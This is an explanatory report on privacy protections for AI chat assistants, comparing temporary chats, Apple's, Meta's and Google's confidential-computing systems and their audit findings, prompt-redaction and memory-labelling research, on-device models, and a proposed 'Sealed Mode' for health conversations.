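Temporary chats do little to keep a conversation from the company, since OpenAI may hold it for up to 30 days and Google possibly for about two months. During that time a reviewer may read it, and a court may order the company to keep it longer. Christakis adds that providers rarely promise to exclude these chats from routine sampling by staff. He also considers them a poor fit for health questions, where memory can make the advice safer.

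### How confidential computing works

*Confidential computing* processes data inside protected hardware that is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists two main properties of such hardware. These are isolation, which keeps out other programs and the company's administrators, and *remote attestation*, which lets a distant device check what software the server is running.

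Meta uses this hardware for Incognito Chat, a mode of its Meta AI assistant that it launched in May 2026. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, describes the steps. If Nora asked about her antidepressants, they would be roughly as follows:

1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the phone runs the real WhatsApp, but not whose phone it is.
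2. The phone connects through another company's relay. The relay sees her internet address but can't read her question, while Meta doesn't see the address. An attacker inside Meta therefore can't easily steer her question to a machine they have tampered with.
3. The server's processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software, which the internet company Cloudflare keeps. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
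5. If it is there, the phone and the server agree on an encryption key that nobody else has. The phone sends the question, and the model answers it inside the protected hardware.
6. When the session ends, the server discards the question and the answer.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that cryptography alone can't force a server to delete a request, so deletion depends on the software. If the approved software secretly copied every question, its fingerprint would still match and Nora's phone would still send hers. So someone independent has to examine the software. The public log helps because Meta can't give one user's phone a special version without leaving a trace others can find.

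If everything works, Meta's reviewers, its advertising systems and a thief who breaks into its databases have nothing to read. A court can't obtain past conversations that the company never had. But someone holding Nora's unlocked phone can still read the chat while it is open. Users can also copy or screenshot the answers, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

### Apple, Meta and Google

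Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the user's device. The table compares it with Private Processing, the system behind Incognito Chat. The table draws on Dittmar and colleagues' study, Meta's guide, Axios, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The entry on Meta's web search comes from TheRouter's *WhatsApp Incognito Chat Launches with Meta AI Private Processing*.

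| | Apple | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | The server software in the form computers run, plus part of the source code | Fingerprints in a public log; Meta promised researchers the server software |
| Outside checks | An academic study, and a research programme with access to test servers | Audits by two security companies |
| Logging | No stored requests; users can see on their device which server software handled them | No stored messages, but operational logs and metrics |
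| Requests to other companies | No protection if the user sends a request to ChatGPT | Optional anonymous web search, which users can turn off |

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it followed the published protocol, with some flaws. Apple's system uses one-time tokens to confirm that a device is allowed to use the service without learning who owns it. But the researchers could use the same token two to five times, and tokens from a different Mac also worked, though Apple's documentation describes a check that should have prevented this. An extra value stored with each token could also link requests from the same device, although only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to make that link. None of these flaws reveals what a user wrote.

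Answers from Apple's servers didn't depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers keep nothing. But the servers could still keep a hidden copy, and outsiders can't rebuild Apple's server software from source code to confirm that it matches Apple's description.

Apple's privacy protections came with a weaker model. On a standard multiple-choice test, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 17% to 23% higher than Apple's server model did when the researchers tested it between December 2025 and March 2026. The gap may have narrowed, because in June Apple announced new models built with Google's technology. It also began running the most demanding requests on Google's servers, under software that Apple controls. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the use of Google's servers was still a preview and that Apple would also keep using its own.

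Meta's system had more serious problems before its release. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. For example, the phone couldn't verify that an attestation was recent, and the servers didn't check that their graphics chips were genuine. According to CyberInsider (2026), Meta addressed all the issues before releasing the first feature. Meta's current guide does describe a check on the graphics chips and a server shutdown if that check fails.

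One of the eight findings was that outsiders could not reproduce the server software, which made independent review harder. NCC Group (2025), the other auditor, read the source code and found no way around the limits on how the system uses data. But it said that full verification would require all the files to be open source and covered by attestation. sysdesign-wiki quotes Meta's promise to make the server software available to researchers, but this would not meet NCC Group's requirement.

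TechRepublic reports that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log and found 30 still at their first version and 10 never set up. Outsiders may therefore not have been able to use the log to catch a change at that time, though the finding doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, at first for features on its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) lists it beside Apple's and Meta's as a system that runs language models in protected hardware. NCC Group reviewed this one too, and concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposure unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. That exception matters because such a system is meant to protect users from the operator as well. There is too little independent research on Google's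 published code and logging to rank its system against the other two.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

All these systems depend on the chips. NCC Group describes the AMD and NVIDIA technologies that Meta uses as fairly new, with "imperfect track records". One known weakness is the *side channel*, where an attacker learns something about protected data from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. AMD considers some of these attacks out of scope, so Meta has to guard against them in other ways.

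Physical access is another weakness. Meta acknowledges in its guide that the memory on its NVIDIA chips is unencrypted, as are the links between chips when a model needs several, but argues that both are too fast to intercept easily. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD servers using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to the memory. With the key that signs attestations, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attack is especially relevant here because the provider may own the building where the servers are kept.

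Apple has tried to reduce this risk on Google's servers. It keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, it also requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers, so one broken chip design shouldn't be enough to defeat the check.

Attacking the hardware is still much harder than reading an ordinary chat as an authorised employee. The relay also makes it hard to single out one person, so an attacker who wanted Nora's question might have to compromise many machines to find it.

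### Removing details before sending

If a user leaves her employer's name out of a message, she doesn't have to trust the provider to protect it. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension that helps with this. It highlights personal details in a message to ChatGPT, including health information, and lets the user replace each with a label such as NAME1 or with something less specific, such as "a city in NY" for "Yonkers, NY". When ChatGPT's answer contains a label, the extension shows the user the original detail instead.

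The researchers tested two versions on 240 text samples. The version using Llama 3, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, found 63% of the personal details on average. The version using GPT-4o found 88%, but it has to send the unedited message to OpenAI first, so it can't protect users who want to keep the message from OpenAI. A conventional detection program found 68%, but with many more false alarms.

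Twelve ChatGPT users then tried both versions. They removed or generalised an average of 8.0 details per satisfactory attempt with GPT-4o, compared with 4.1 with Llama 3, yet rated the two versions about equally. The sample is too small to rule out a difference in ratings, but the result suggests that users don't easily notice what a detector has missed.

Editing the messages made the answers only slightly worse. GPT-4o rated replies to the edited messages against replies to the originals on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. Content scores averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 for most tasks, but 2.4 for analysing a table full of labels. The comparison included only attempts that had satisfied the user, so it left out the cases where editing worsened the answers most. One participant who removed some health information expected worse feedback but got almost the same answer.

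*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured how much sensitive detail could in principle be deleted from prompts or made more general without making the answers unacceptably worse. For open-ended requests to GPT-5, 85.7% of the sensitive details could be deleted and another 8.6% made more general. With a very small model, the figures were only 19.3% and 11.0%. The researchers found these limits by searching through edited versions of each prompt, which people can't do before they press "send". The result still suggests that people give the best models far more sensitive detail than the models need.

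Removing details from a message protects them from anyone who later obtains it, including the provider, a tracker, a court or a thief. But they can still read the rest. As with the query-rewriting tool by Dash and colleagues, the topic stays visible, and a model may infer some of the missing details from what remains.

### Memory that keeps sensitive values on the device

An assistant that stores only blanks in place of sensitive details can't use those details later. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that hides each detail's value but keeps its type. A small model on the user's device finds sensitive details and replaces each with a label for its type, such as "email 1". The device keeps the list that matches labels to values. The provider's memory stores only the labels, and the device fills in the values when a reply comes back.

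Users can choose how much to hide. The design leaves ordinary preferences readable and sorts everything else into three levels: details that identify someone, details that could seriously harm them (such as health records), and passwords or other secrets that give immediate access.

The researchers connected the design to three existing memory systems and asked questions about what users had said earlier. The table shows the share of correct answers with all three levels hidden.

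| Memory system | Nothing hidden | Details blanked out | Labels without a type | Labels with a type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

Labels with a type cost only about one percentage point, while blanking out the details cost 17 to 42.

This works well when the assistant only has to repeat a value, such as when it addresses a letter to "name 1". But it can't warn Nora that a cough medicine interacts with "medication 1", because the placeholder hides which drug she takes. Users would have to leave such details readable or do without the warning.

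The other limit is that detection is imperfect. The best version of the detector scored 86% on the researchers' own test and 94% on a test adapted from other work, where personal details were rarer. Both misses and false alarms lower these scores. If the detector missed 5% of mentions at random, a diagnosis that Nora mentioned in 20 messages would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

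Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 200 invented users, and it had been trained on conversations generated in the same way, so real messages may be harder for it. They measured how well it found details, but not whether an attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text. They say it is fast enough for phones, but they timed it on a server's graphics chip.

### Models that run on the user's own device

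A model that runs entirely on Nora's laptop doesn't send her conversation to anyone, so no provider can train on it, review it or use it for advertising. She has to trust the program that runs the model, which could still send data out, but she can disconnect the laptop from the internet and see whether the model still works. A thief, malicious software or a partner who knows her password could still get the conversation from the laptop.

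According to Christakis, models that run on a personal computer are usually smaller and less capable than those in the cloud, generally lack lasting memory, web access and voice, and need good hardware and some technical skill. The local version of Rescriber, for example, needed a recent Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory just to find personal details. A local model can probably write a short letter with dates and "a medical condition", but a question about drug interactions needs more reliable knowledge.

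Phones increasingly combine both approaches, and users may not know which one they are using. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices proofread and rewrote text locally but sent it to Private Cloud Compute for a summary or a list of key points. The devices didn't tell users when they did this and had no setting to allow only local models. Nora could reasonably assume that summarising her doctor's email was as private as correcting its spelling.

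### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes that providers offer a *Sealed Mode* for sensitive topics, starting with health, that combines rules with technical limits. The provider would not train on these conversations, use them for advertising or pick them at random for review, and it would delete them quickly. It would store them separately under strong encryption, and ideally process them with confidential computing.

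Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a health profile of the user's conditions, medications and allergies, with the user's permission. The user could view and delete the profile, and the ordinary assistant could never use it. Nora could then get a warning about cough medicine without the ordinary assistant mentioning her depression in a letter to her landlord. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health already separates memories in this way.

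Losing personalisation is therefore a weaker objection to Sealed Mode than to existing systems. Axios notes that Apple's approach limits how much of a person's history it can use to personalise later answers. Incognito Chat loses its context as soon as the user closes the app or locks the phone, so it couldn't check on someone a week after a crisis. Askhoma's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* reports that WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, has said WhatsApp may let users keep some of these conversations inside the protected system.

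The drawbacks of these safeguards are harder to dismiss. Cathcart said that protected hardware brings extra demands and that reducing delays was essential to making Incognito Chat usable. According to CyberInsider, the phone has to resend the earlier conversation with every request because the server keeps nothing. The mode also handled only text at launch, so Nora couldn't have uploaded her certificate. A provider would also earn less from conversations it can't use for training or advertising. Christakis accepts that his proposals may raise costs, slow the service or limit its features, but argues that companies should state these drawbacks openly instead of quietly making the private option worse.

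The most serious objection is that providers can't easily detect abuse or help someone in danger if they can't read conversations. To stop people from using Sealed Mode to hide abuse, Christakis would limit it to health and wellbeing and have it refuse other requests. But topics overlap. Nora's letter is about both her health and her job, so a strict filter might refuse to help her.

He would also keep automatic checks for dangers such as an imminent risk of suicide, and let a human see the conversation in rare cases under written rules. This weakens the technical guarantee, because the protected server would need a way to send conversations out, and a provider or a government could later widen the rules for using it. Publishing the software would at least let outsiders see under what conditions it sends a conversation to a person, and they could use attestation to check whether the rules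 had changed.

Meta's Incognito Chat can refuse or redirect harmful requests, according to Particle.news' *Meta Launches ‘Incognito Chat’ for Private Meta AI Conversations on WhatsApp*. But Meta's guide says the company can't see what its safety classifiers decide, or infer it from the amount of data passing between them. The assistant can still suggest a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide, but no one at Meta will know whether it did.

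A chat without a log protects the company as well as the user, because there is no record of what the assistant said. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI, might never have learned what ChatGPT told him if he had used a mode that deletes everything. Letting users keep an encrypted copy that only they can open would preserve some evidence, though relatives would need the key.
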